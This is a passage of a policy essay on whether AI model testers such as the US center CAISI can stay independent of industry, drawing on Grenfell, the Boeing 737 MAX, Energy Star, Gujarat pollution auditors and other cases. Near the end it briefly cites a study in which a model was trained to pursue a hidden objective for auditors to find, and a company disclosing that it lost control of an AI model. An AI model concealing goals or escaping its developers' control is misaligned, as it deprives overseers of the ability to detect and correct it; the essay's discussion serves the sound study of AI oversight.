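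The tester can still favour companies by what it chooses to examine. The railways were most enthusiastic about the ICC's powers when it used them on trucks and barges. The US center's task list includes assessing foreign models, and American developers would not object if it published report after report on the faults of Chinese ones. Each report could be accurate, but the work would still favour American developers by taking staff time away from testing their models.

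The unread railway agreement is also a close parallel. The commissioners could avoid both approving it and lying about it by not asking for a copy. A tester who has heard that a developer's engineers found a dangerous ability in an early version of a model can likewise avoid an awkward report by never requesting the results. Justice Department lawyers exposed the commission's failure to ask because they could demand documents independently, which few outsiders can do with an AI developer.

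The US center has no formal powers, whereas the OTS had them and did not use them. The center tells a developer what it has found and, if the developer promises to fix the fault, must largely rely on that promise, as the OTS did with WaMu for four years. This is normal for a voluntary tester, even when everyone involved is honest and strict. The center's only substitute for enforcement is to test again and tell others if the fault is still there, so a ban on publication takes away much more from it than it would have taken from the OTS.

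No developer provides an eighth of the center's budget through fees, and none can switch to another federal supervisor by changing its charter. But a developer can decline to sign a testing agreement or give its model to a private evaluator instead. Aircraft certification and building-product testing better show what happens when companies have that much choice over who tests them.

Fannie Mae's method would work almost unchanged against the center. The center depends on yearly appropriations, and its budget is only $10 million, so a cut too small to be noticed elsewhere in Washington would hurt it. A company would need only one sympathetic legislator on the subcommittee that funds it. The company would probably have less motive than Fannie Mae, which faced a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars, because the center can't fine anyone. But the center would also be less able to defend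 itself. OFHEO learned about the lobbying campaign because its examiners could demand Fannie Mae's internal records, and it then published what it found. The center needs permission both to see a company's records and to publish its findings.

The bank study suggests that regulators can also be lenient without being lobbied. State examiners went easier on banks partly because they cared about the local economy. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which works to help American companies prosper, and since 2025 the center's official tasks have included protecting those companies from burdensome regulation abroad. Its managers might play down a fault in an American model out of a similar concern for American companies.

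A version of the rotation could test this. The center and its British counterpart could each examine the same models from American developers, with equal access and time, and take turns going first. If the British testers called faults serious twice as often, one body would be misjudging them. Later accidents and attacks might show which one, as the banks' later troubles did. The rotation alone would not show whether the companies had caused the difference.

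## What happens when companies choose, pay or act as their own testers?

An AI developer can hire a private evaluator or have its own staff test the model instead of going to the US center. Companies in older industries have had similar choices for decades. British makers of building materials chose and paid the firms that certified their products. Boeing employees approved parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. Most appliance makers could once get Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products, by filling in a form.

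### How a tester becomes friendly

Suppose a manufacturer can choose between two testers who charge the same fee. One fails four products in ten and the other fails one in ten. A manufacturer with doubts about its product will probably hire the second. The stricter tester's managers will notice that orders are falling and can work out why. This pressure acts faster than political pressure, because a tester loses the fee as soon as a client leaves, while a public body that loses a company's support may have its budget cut the following year.

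The people who rely on the certificate would prefer the stricter tester, but they don't hire the tester and usually see only the certificate. An architect choosing insulation can't tell from a certificate how many products the tester rejects.

Once the tester is hired, its staff deal with the client's engineers every week. When a sample fails, the engineers ask why, and a helpful tester explains. The client supplies the next sample and often builds the test rig, since it knows the product best. It also owns the results, so it can keep failures to itself, pay for more attempts, and show buyers only a genuine pass. If a faulty product has a one in four chance of passing any single test by luck, four attempts give it a 68% chance of passing at least once.

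A tester can properly tell a manufacturer about a fault, since the manufacturer can't fix it otherwise, and can fairly test the product again if it has changed. The tester becomes a friendly certifier when its staff advise the manufacturer on passing the test rather than on making the product safer, or when they leave unfavorable details out of the report.

### The certifiers of Grenfell Tower's cladding

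In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The flames spread up the outside through panels and insulation added in a recent refurbishment. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers used certificates issued by commercial bodies to reassure customers, and that by the time of the refurbishment these certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool".

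Two of the organisations it examined were the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that ran large fire tests, and the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certified building products. A third, Local Authority Building Control (LABC), represents the councils' building inspectors.

| Product | Place on the tower | Who tested or certified it | What buyers were not told |
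|---|---|---|---|
| Reynobond 55 PE | Outer panels | BBA certificate | Panels folded into the shape used on the tower had burned much worse in the maker's own tests |
| Celotex RS5000 | Most of the insulation | BRE test, LABC certificate | The wall that passed contained extra fire-resistant boards |
| Kingspan K15 | A little of the insulation | BRE test, BBA and LABC certificates | The successful test, in 2005, was of an older version of the product |

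In early 2014, a wall containing Celotex's insulation failed a fire test at BRE. For a second test in May, Celotex put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at the critical points. The wall passed, and BRE's report did not mention the boards. The inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit in the arrangement. It also found that BRE staff had advised Celotex and Kingspan on how best to satisfy the test criteria, and that BRE had sometimes prioritised its customers and its standing in the industry over rigour and public safety.

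The BBA knew less because Arconic, which made the outer panels, withheld its worst test results. The inquiry found that Arconic caused the BBA to make a statement that Arconic knew was false. But it also blamed the BBA's incompetence and its habit of accommodating customers instead of holding them to their contracts. The BBA had never resolved the conflict between attracting clients and investigating them rigorously for the people who read its certificates.

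Commercial pressure does not explain all of BRE's failures. The government privatised BRE in 1997, but the inquiry traced its poor work on external walls back to 1991, when it was still a public laboratory. Government clients can also withhold bad results. In 2001 the government had BRE test panels of the kind later used on Grenfell, and they burned violently. Officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules.

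Britain also had a body to check the certifiers, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The inquiry found that UKAS's assessments lacked rigour and relied too much on the candour of the organisations being assessed. Another layer of supervision helps only if the supervisors examine the tests directly.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator whose duties would include testing and certifying products. The Construction Index, a trade publication, read this as a call to replace private certification with state certification. In its 2025 response, the government agreed to create a regulator but did not want it to issue certificates, because it would then have to police its own work. If government ran the tests, testers would no longer be paid by the companies they test, but someone outside the testing office would still need to check the results.

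### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. That gives it much more power than the US center has over AI models, but the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft. So for decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking. The FAA used to select these employees itself, but in 2005 it issued a rule that let companies choose and manage them.

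When the FAA was certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that acted on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

The MAX had new flight software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

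The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when the software activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator session, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

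Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. In 2016 Boeing changed the software so it could move the tail surface that controls the nose about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that key FAA engineers, who were deciding how much of the approval to leave to Boeing, did not know about the change.

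The employees worked for the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee blamed delegation in part, but it also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists.

Boeing and aerospace trade associations had supported wider delegation, and in October 2018, three weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that pushed the FAA to make fuller use of it. The law can't have caused the faulty approval, because the FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017, but it reflects the industry's desire for faster certification. Having manufacturers' own employees do more of the work was one way to get that without giving the FAA more engineers.

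Congress partly reversed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses. Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work, and must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on certain new features. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against these employees. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, a job the agency had taken back after the crashes.

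There is a good case for some delegation. Flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Banning delegation would also exclude some of the people who understand the aircraft best.

Anthropic's proposal for a government power to block dangerous models would regulate AI roughly like aircraft. People who want this kind of regulation therefore need to consider who would examine the models. A small agency with the power to refuse a licence may have to ask the developer's own engineers whether to refuse one. The FAA could at least check manufacturers' answers against decades of accident investigations and detailed technical standards, but an AI agency would start with much less of either.

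### Energy Star's fake products

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992 and later ran it with the Energy Department. The voluntary label shows buyers which products use less energy than comparable ones. By 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers. For most kinds of product, manufacturers measured and reported the energy use themselves.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this arrangement with a sting. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four companies, gave them websites and rented mailboxes, and applied for the Energy Star label for 20 nonexistent products. They claimed figures that met the programme's criteria, to test whether anyone would notice that the claims were false.

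| Check that the programme required | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's word only | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Confirmation by an outside body | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 2 | 3 |

One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had accepted its energy figures, and officials admitted that probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor was approved within 30 minutes. The claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on the official list prompted a question, but an email from the fake company confirming the figure settled it.

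Both rejections came after officials checked with an outside body. They rejected a fan because the designated trade association had never tested it, and a light bulb because it lacked a result from an accredited laboratory. The fake company's website showed its air cleaner as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. Officials were supposed to check whether the air cleaner met a laboratory's safety standard, but they asked the company whether it did, accepted its reply and never contacted the laboratory.

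The programme did have other protections. It re-tested some products already on sale, and manufacturers sometimes tested competitors' products and reported false claims. Complaints from competitors led to a 2008 agreement between the Energy Department and LG on how to test some of LG's refrigerators. GAO did not examine how well these protections worked, but by the time they caught a false claim, people had already bought the product.

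### How outside testing changed the programme

The EPA had begun planning stricter checks before the sting became public. It required outside certification from 1 January 2011 and had received about 10,000 new product submissions by May, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). Under the current rule, described in Energy Star's *Third-Party Certification*, a laboratory recognised by the EPA must test each product and a recognised certification body must review the results before the product can carry the label.

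Manufacturers remained involved in testing under the new system. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* notes that a manufacturer's own laboratory could still run the tests if a certification body witnessed or supervised them. Manufacturers also still paid for certification, so certifiers could have a reason to please them.

Re-testing limits what a certifier can do undetected. *ENERGY STAR® Testing and Verification* explains that the EPA's side of the programme aimed to have certification bodies re-test at least 10% of certified basic models. The EPA can nominate up to half of the products to be re-tested, and the certification bodies must pick the rest at random, according to Energy Star. A manufacturer therefore can't count on steering every re-test towards its best model. If it has ten models with false figures and each has an independent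 10% chance of being re-tested, the chance that at least one is re-tested is about 65%.

These rules address the weakness that the sting exposed, because a fake refrigerator would now need a real laboratory's result or a forged one that got past a certifier's review. A certifier might still give a real refrigerator the benefit of the doubt.

### Manufacturers who defended the label

Manufacturers continued to support Energy Star after its testing became stricter. When the first Trump administration proposed ending the programme's funding in 2017, the House passed a spending package that kept that funding at $31 million (Harris and Hodges, 2017, *Whither Energy Star*). Joseph McGuire, the president of the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers, told a House subcommittee that November that ending or privatising the programme was not a good way to preserve its neutrality and consumers'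 confidence. His association had also worked with the appropriations committees on language supporting the programme (McGuire, 2017, *Testimony*).

McGuire had practical reasons for wanting Energy Star to survive. Federal agencies could buy only Energy Star models in many categories, and many retailers gave floor space mainly to products with the label. If the label disappeared or people stopped trusting it, manufacturers would lose the money they had spent qualifying for it.

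But the same manufacturers wanted lighter checks. A draft House bill would have let companies stop using outside certifiers after complying with all the programme's rules for 18 months. Companies that later broke the rules would have had to return to outside certification, and testing of products already on sale would have continued. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics makers, supported the bill. Johnson (2017), in *Written Statement of Douglas K. Johnson*, argued that outside certification raised costs and slowed new products, and that the industry had a uniformly good record of compliance.

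That argument is reasonable for products whose faults do limited damage and show up in later tests, but it is weaker where a company's good record depends on the checks it wants to escape. McGuire's association wanted outside certification only if the government found it necessary for the programme's integrity. It estimated that qualifying all of a company's product categories cost more than $200,000 on average. It also asked Congress to bar class actions over disqualified products and to let manufacturers challenge a disqualification in court. In a survey by the food-equipment trade association NAFEM (*Your ENERGY STAR program feedback*), 60% of the members who responded thought manufacturers should have the option of certifying their own products.

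Congress did not pass the draft bill, and outside certification survived. In 2025 the second Trump administration tried again to end Energy Star. More than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, advocacy groups and local governments had asked it not to in a letter that April. Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026) reports that Congress responded by giving the programme just over $33 million, in a budget package that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. According to Utility Dive, this was the first time Congress had set a mandatory annual spending level for the programme.

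The money did not bring back the staff who had left in 2025, and their absence slowed the certification of new products. On 3 March 2026 the EPA and the Energy Department agreed to put the Energy Department in charge. EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026) says the move should be complete by July 2027. Appliance makers welcomed the agreement. They had asked for such a move in 2017, partly because they thought the EPA had strayed beyond energy efficiency. A trade group for plumbing and heating suppliers wrote in ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026) that it wants the transition to avoid "unnecessary regulatory expansion". In mid-2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed another $33 million or so for fiscal 2027, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*.

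Industry support does not have to make a tester weaker. Manufacturers kept defending Energy Star after it became stricter because they valued a label that buyers trusted, and almost 90% of Americans recognise it. The US center has no label of comparable value, and a bad report from it could cost a developer far more than losing the label on one refrigerator would cost an appliance maker.

### The Gujarat experiment

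The best evidence on who should choose and pay a tester comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports the results. Every year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured the pollution in their smoke and waste water and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

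The economists worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The new system changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

1. The economists assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of a payment from the plant.
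3. Independent engineers went back to some of the plants, which they chose at random, and repeated the measurements. The auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if people were choosing numbers that passed.

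Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference is unlikely to be merely the result of the new system attracting more honest people.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

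The economists introduced the changes as a package, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The fixed fee was also higher than many auditors earned under the usual system, so some of the improvement may have come from paying enough for a proper audit. Researchers watched the process closely for two years, and a regulator might not keep repeating the measurements after they left. Still, the regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

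### Why AI is harder to audit than a chimney

The economists had 473 plants, so they could compare two large groups and be fairly sure that luck did not explain the difference. There are only about half a dozen American frontier developers. If a government put three under a new system and three under the old one, a single unusual model could decide the result.

Few people are also able to test a frontier model well. Energy Star says it draws on more than twenty certification bodies and over 500 laboratories. Suppose only three organisations could test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and a developer released six models a year. With random assignment, each tester could expect to get that developer about twice a year. The testers would soon know all the developers, and some might also want to sell them other services. If two of the three already worked for a developer and had to stand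 aside, the assignment would no longer be random.

Random assignment would still help with only three testers, because a developer could not drop one for writing a harsh report. Paying testers from a common pool would stop developers from withholding a tester's fee. Companies could still lobby over the size of the pool or who runs it, so the political pressure described earlier would remain.

Measurement is a greater difficulty. An engineer can take another sample from a chimney and compare the amount of particles with a legal limit, but an AI model has no single reading of that kind. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), which proposes that companies buy oversight from private regulators licensed by government, points out that developers cannot anticipate or test every use of a general model. Outside testers have the same problem. If one team finds that a model can help with a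 cyberattack and another does not, the second team may have been lenient or may have tried different prompts.

A repeat test can confirm a fault that the first tester reported, since the second team can follow the same steps. It is much less reliable for finding faults that the first tester missed or, in the case of a friendly certifier, left out. Testers could also face a version of GAO's sting, in which someone gives them a model with a known fault and checks whether they find and report it. Samuel Marks and colleagues tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could use the model only as an outside customer would, did not.

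That exercise tested the teams' skill rather than their honesty, and they had no client to please. But the fourth team's failure shows that a developer who no longer chose or paid the tester could still weaken a test by restricting access.

Accurate reports also reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator could punish the worst plants. Better incentives could make a private AI tester's report more truthful, but the developer would have less reason to act on it if neither the public nor an agency with enforcement powers could read it.

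## Would a testing body be safer without industry allies?

The examples of the railway commission and the Grenfell certifiers are good reasons to keep an industry at arm's length. But a testing body that does so still needs someone to ask for its budget every year. In 1995 Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress and sought spending cuts. Congress eliminated all funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had no industry support. It also cut the budget of the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), which a group of surgeons opposed, by almost a quarter, and the agency gave up the work the surgeons objected to.

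### How Congress closed its own technical office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because many members were tired of relying on the White House for technical advice. Over the next 23 years its staff produced about 750 reports and papers, under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of trouble by refusing to endorse legislation. Its reports set out options for Congress instead.

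The House spending bill of June 1995 contained no money for OTA, whose budget was about $22 million. OTA's supporters proposed a smaller office with $15 million and came close to saving it.

| Vote in 1995 | To save OTA | Against |
|---|---|---|
| House, June | 213 | 214 |
| House, repeat of the same vote | 220 | 204 |
| Senate, 20 July | 45 | 54 |

House leaders agreed to repeat the first vote after Democrats complained that two of their members had been trying to vote when it closed, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). Negotiators from the two chambers then dropped the $15 million. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that they agreed with Senator Harry Reid that OTA was "a luxury". In September the Senate passed the final bill 94 to 4. That vote covered all of Congress's own spending,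 of which OTA had made up about 1%.

Those involved gave several reasons for the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, granted that OTA had done a good job but said other congressional agencies could do the same work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* also lists complaints that reports came out after Congress had decided, and that some were biased, above all a study of President Reagan's missile defence plan. Vic Fazio, a Democrat who tried to save the office, told The Washington Spectator that Republicans had wanted a symbol (*The Quiet Defunding of the OTA*).

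Fred Weingarten, who had managed one of OTA's programmes, thought its mission made it vulnerable. In *OTA victim of politics, budget cuts*, he wrote that analysis that serves no special interest "makes no political friends" and makes a lot of enemies over time. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) finds few enemies, but also concludes that OTA's neutrality had left it without a constituency. The narrow votes make this plausible. If five senators had changed sides in July, the rescue would have passed, and a few companies that valued OTA's reports might have persuaded them. But Republican leaders wanted a visible cut and might have fought harder in response.

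Congress never repealed OTA's statute, so the office still exists in law but has no money or staff. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against reviving it, although its supporters wanted only $2.5 million, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). The US center could end up in the same position if Congress gave it a statute and later stopped funding it.

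### How back surgeons cut down a health agency

AHCPR paid for research into which medical treatments work and published guidelines for doctors. One of its research teams reviewed the studies of lower-back pain and found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae and often causes complications. The agency then issued a back-pain guideline that drew on the team's work.

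The North American Spine Society, the surgeons' professional body, attacked the team's methods and accused the agency of wasting taxpayers' money. A back surgeon named Neil Kahanovitz founded a group to organise letters to Congress. One of his patients worked for Representative Henry Bonilla, who became a leader of the effort to end the agency's funding. The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* quotes this account from a 2003 history of the agency. A maker of surgical devices also sued unsuccessfully to block the back-pain report (Friends of Cancer Research's *New Effort Reopens a Medical Minefield*).

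The surgeons were lucky in their timing because many Republicans already associated AHCPR with President Clinton's failed health plan and saw guidelines as interference in medicine. The agency survived, but its budget fell from $162 million in fiscal 1995 to $125 million the next year. In 1996 its head told the House subcommittee in charge of its funding that the agency would stop writing guidelines.

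That June the subcommittee cut another $19 million and restored it the same day. AHCPR's *Media Advisory Regarding FY97 Funding* (1996) credits "a strong show of broad-based support from the health care industry". An agency has reason to thank its supporters in public, but the quick reversal suggests that their support mattered. In 1999 Congress renewed the agency under a new name, without the duty to support guidelines. The renewal had overwhelming support, according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003).

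Industry allies therefore rescued AHCPR's budget, which nobody managed to do for OTA. But they did so after AHCPR had given up the guidelines, so we don't know whether they would have protected it while it was still offending surgeons.

The surgeons also influenced the agency without being its allies, getting much of what they wanted by attacking it. A testing body without industry allies could face the same problem if one frontier developer lobbied against it while the others stayed neutral.

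### Why a company might want a strict tester

AHCPR had escaped an earlier dispute more easily. In 1993 three groups of eye doctors attacked its study of cataract surgery. They stopped when the study's data helped them discredit a government report that many cataract operations were inappropriate, and get rid of a guideline that some insurers had used to refuse payment. The eye doctors could hardly have won those arguments with their own figures. An industry that has to persuade sceptics needs evidence from a source it doesn't control, so its support need not make a tester lenient.

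In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole model a product owner who has to convince users that the product is good. The owner can choose among certifiers, some of which care more about the owner's interests than others, and picks the friendliest one whose approval will still convince users. A certifier that approves everything is useless to the owner because users learn nothing from its approval.

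For example, suppose a bank will buy an AI model only if it is at least 90% sure that the model is safe to use. Every tester passes all the safe models, but some testers also pass many unsafe ones. If the bank starts out with confidence *p* that the model is safe, and the tester passes a share *x* of unsafe models, then after a pass the bank's confidence is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·*x*)

Setting this equal to 0.9 gives the softest tester that the company can use.

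| Bank's confidence before the test | Largest share of unsafe models the tester can pass |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 100% |

In Lerner and Tirole's model, a company that customers already trust can use a soft tester or none at all, while one they distrust needs a strict tester. Demand for strictness should therefore rise after a scare. OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules in September 2026 fits that prediction, because it came less than two months after the company disclosed that it had lost control of an AI model. But a company in Lerner and Tirole's model never wants more strictness than it needs to make the sale.

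A tester also has to resist selling passes. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005), the economist Roland Strausz studied a certifier that can take a bribe to approve a bad product. If buyers find out, they stop trusting its certificates and it loses its future business. It stays honest only if that business is worth more than the bribe. Strausz concluded that honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge if bribery were impossible. He also found that honest certification tends towards a single certifier, because certifiers who share the market each have less business to lose.

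A certifier has less to lose from taking a bribe when it shares the market with others. Suppose a single certifier makes $2 million a year and values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, so its future profits are worth $18 million today. It would refuse a $5 million bribe if buyers were sure to find out. If four certifiers shared the business equally, each would have only $4.5 million to lose and would take the bribe.

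Companies can influence a public testing body without bribing anyone, for example by offering to lobby for a larger budget. Staff who go along risk losing their standing with Congress and other researchers, but an office with a small budget and no permanent director has little to lose, so it may be easier to win over. If the companies help it grow, it has more reason to protect its reputation, provided it would lose the larger budget if people stopped believing its reports. If it would lose the budget only by annoying the companies, the extra money makes it more cautious about criticizing them.

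### When reputation fails to keep a tester strict

In Strausz's model, buyers learn the truth about a product after they use it. Buyers of an AI model may learn years later that it had a dangerous ability, or may never learn. If they discover only one false certificate in four, the lone certifier in the example above faces an expected loss of $4.5 million, so it takes the $5 million bribe. Confidential AI tests give outsiders even less information than the certificates for Grenfell Tower's cladding did.

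Customers also care most about their own losses. A bank wants to know whether an AI agent will send money to the wrong account. It has much less reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Commercial demand for honest testing is therefore weakest for biological weapons and attacks on third parties, which are among the main dangers governments set up testing bodies to examine. A large customer might still worry about being associated with a disaster, but probably not enough to pay for testing as strict as the public needs.

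Some companies may want political or legal cover more than credibility. After an accident, an executive can tell a congressional committee that the government tested the model and let the company release it. Under OpenAI's June plan, developers would also get relief from some state laws as part of a federal system that includes testing. A soft test serves these purposes as well as a strict one, at least until a scandal makes people examine how the staff ran it. Appliance makers had more to lose from soft testing because they needed buyers to trust the Energy Star label.

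### Nuclear operators who policed one another

A careless competitor can ruin even a careful company. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees recounts INPO's history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). As the title suggests, each utility depended on the others to avoid another accident, because one more might have turned the public against all of them.

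INPO examined each plant with teams that included experienced staff on loan from other utilities, and graded what they found. It kept the grades from the public but used them to pressure chief executives in front of their peers. Executives could dismiss a government inspector as ignorant of the business more easily than they could dismiss the heads of other nuclear utilities.

Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's management, and its top executives soon left. INPO's demands carried more weight because the utilities knew that the regulator could close a plant. The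 regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's later improvement was due to INPO.

AI companies depend to some extent on each other's safety, because a catastrophe involving one company's model could lead Congress to restrict them all. But most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, which gives them less reason to reveal their own faults to each other and more reason to enjoy a rival's embarrassment.

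Rivalry between developers can help a public tester. A developer that thinks its models are the safest gains if every company faces the same strict test, and it may defend the tester's staff when a competitor complains. If five developers each did a fifth of the industry's lobbying for the tester, a harsh report on one of them would put only a fifth of that lobbying at risk. The staff would have much more to lose by offending a company that did most of it.

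Companies are less likely to disagree about rules that affect all of them. Each might want the tester to delay a competitor's model, but none gains much from a rule that delays every model by two months. Rivalry therefore protects findings about particular companies better than it protects strict requirements that apply to every company.

### What industry support did for the US center in 2026

By May 2026 the US center, CAISI, had stronger ties with the industry than ever. That month it announced that it had testing agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave its staff versions of models with reduced safeguards or none. Yet over the same year the center lost much of its control over its own work.

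| 2026 | What happened | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days | His earlier work at Anthropic |
| May | The Commerce Department took details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website | None |
| June | Officials told the center to stop publishing reports on models | A new executive order and fears of misuse |
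| July | The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months | None |
| Autumn | Officials asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House | Poor coordination with the Commerce Department |

Burns's removal shows that industry ties can be a liability. The White House pushed him out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. A testing body almost has to hire from the industry to get its knowledge, but those hires can also make a company's opponents hostile to the body.

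The order to stop publishing came about a week after OpenAI called for a stronger center. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave it. Officials were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they disagreed about who should review the models. The order applied while the administration carried out Trump's June executive order, but the Associated Press reported that the center still wasn't publishing its research in November.

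The halt was partial. In July the center and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Reports that cover only Chinese models suit American developers, so one could suspect capture.

There is more evidence of control by the executive than by companies. No company is known to have asked for the order, and the order fits the officials' own disputes and security worries. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained that the center had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which American developers had no obvious reason to want hidden. In his letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026) asked for the specific justification for this year's changes at the center.

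The public loses access to findings about American models whichever explanation is right, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the companies caused the silence, the center's managers could try to depend on them less. If the White House ordered it, cutting ties with the companies would not lift the order and would leave the center with fewer defenders.

The companies' support may still have helped in other ways. The center stayed open and kept testing. It received a $10 million loan spread over two years on top of its $10 million appropriation, bringing its 2026 funds to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The administration has also asked Congress for a larger appropriation. The companies' influence on these outcomes is hard to judge, since officials had their own reasons to want better tests.

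The companies had lobbied publicly mostly for money and a statute, which only Congress can provide. A White House official can remove a director or hold back a report without Congress. The companies also had good reason not to quarrel with the administration over publication, which may explain OpenAI's public silence about the order in July. A company may want a well-funded tester but be unwilling to fight for the tester's freedom to publish.

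Other allies had no more success. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let the center publish "to the extent possible", according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement from his office. He argued that the center's work helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and supported American researchers. Budd belongs to the president's party and his arguments should have appealed to the administration, but he did not get the order lifted.

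The center also had little say in the government's most drastic decision about AI models that year, when the Commerce Department took the Anthropic model off the market. Transformer reports that the center's staff appear to have tested the model days earlier, but that their findings influenced the decision less than several senior officials and business leaders with access to the president did. Some people told the Associated Press that moving the center closer to the White House could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The move could also make it easier for the same senior officials to hold back an awkward report.

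### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute, like the US center, has no direct regulatory powers and needs the companies' cooperation to test models before release. But it has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press puts the budget ratio at about eight to one. The two figures roughly agree if Transformer counted the American loan, which would raise the center's budget from $10 million to $15 million and lower the AP's ratio to a little over five to one. Either way, the British institute has considerably more money per employee, which it can spend on pay, computing power or outside research.

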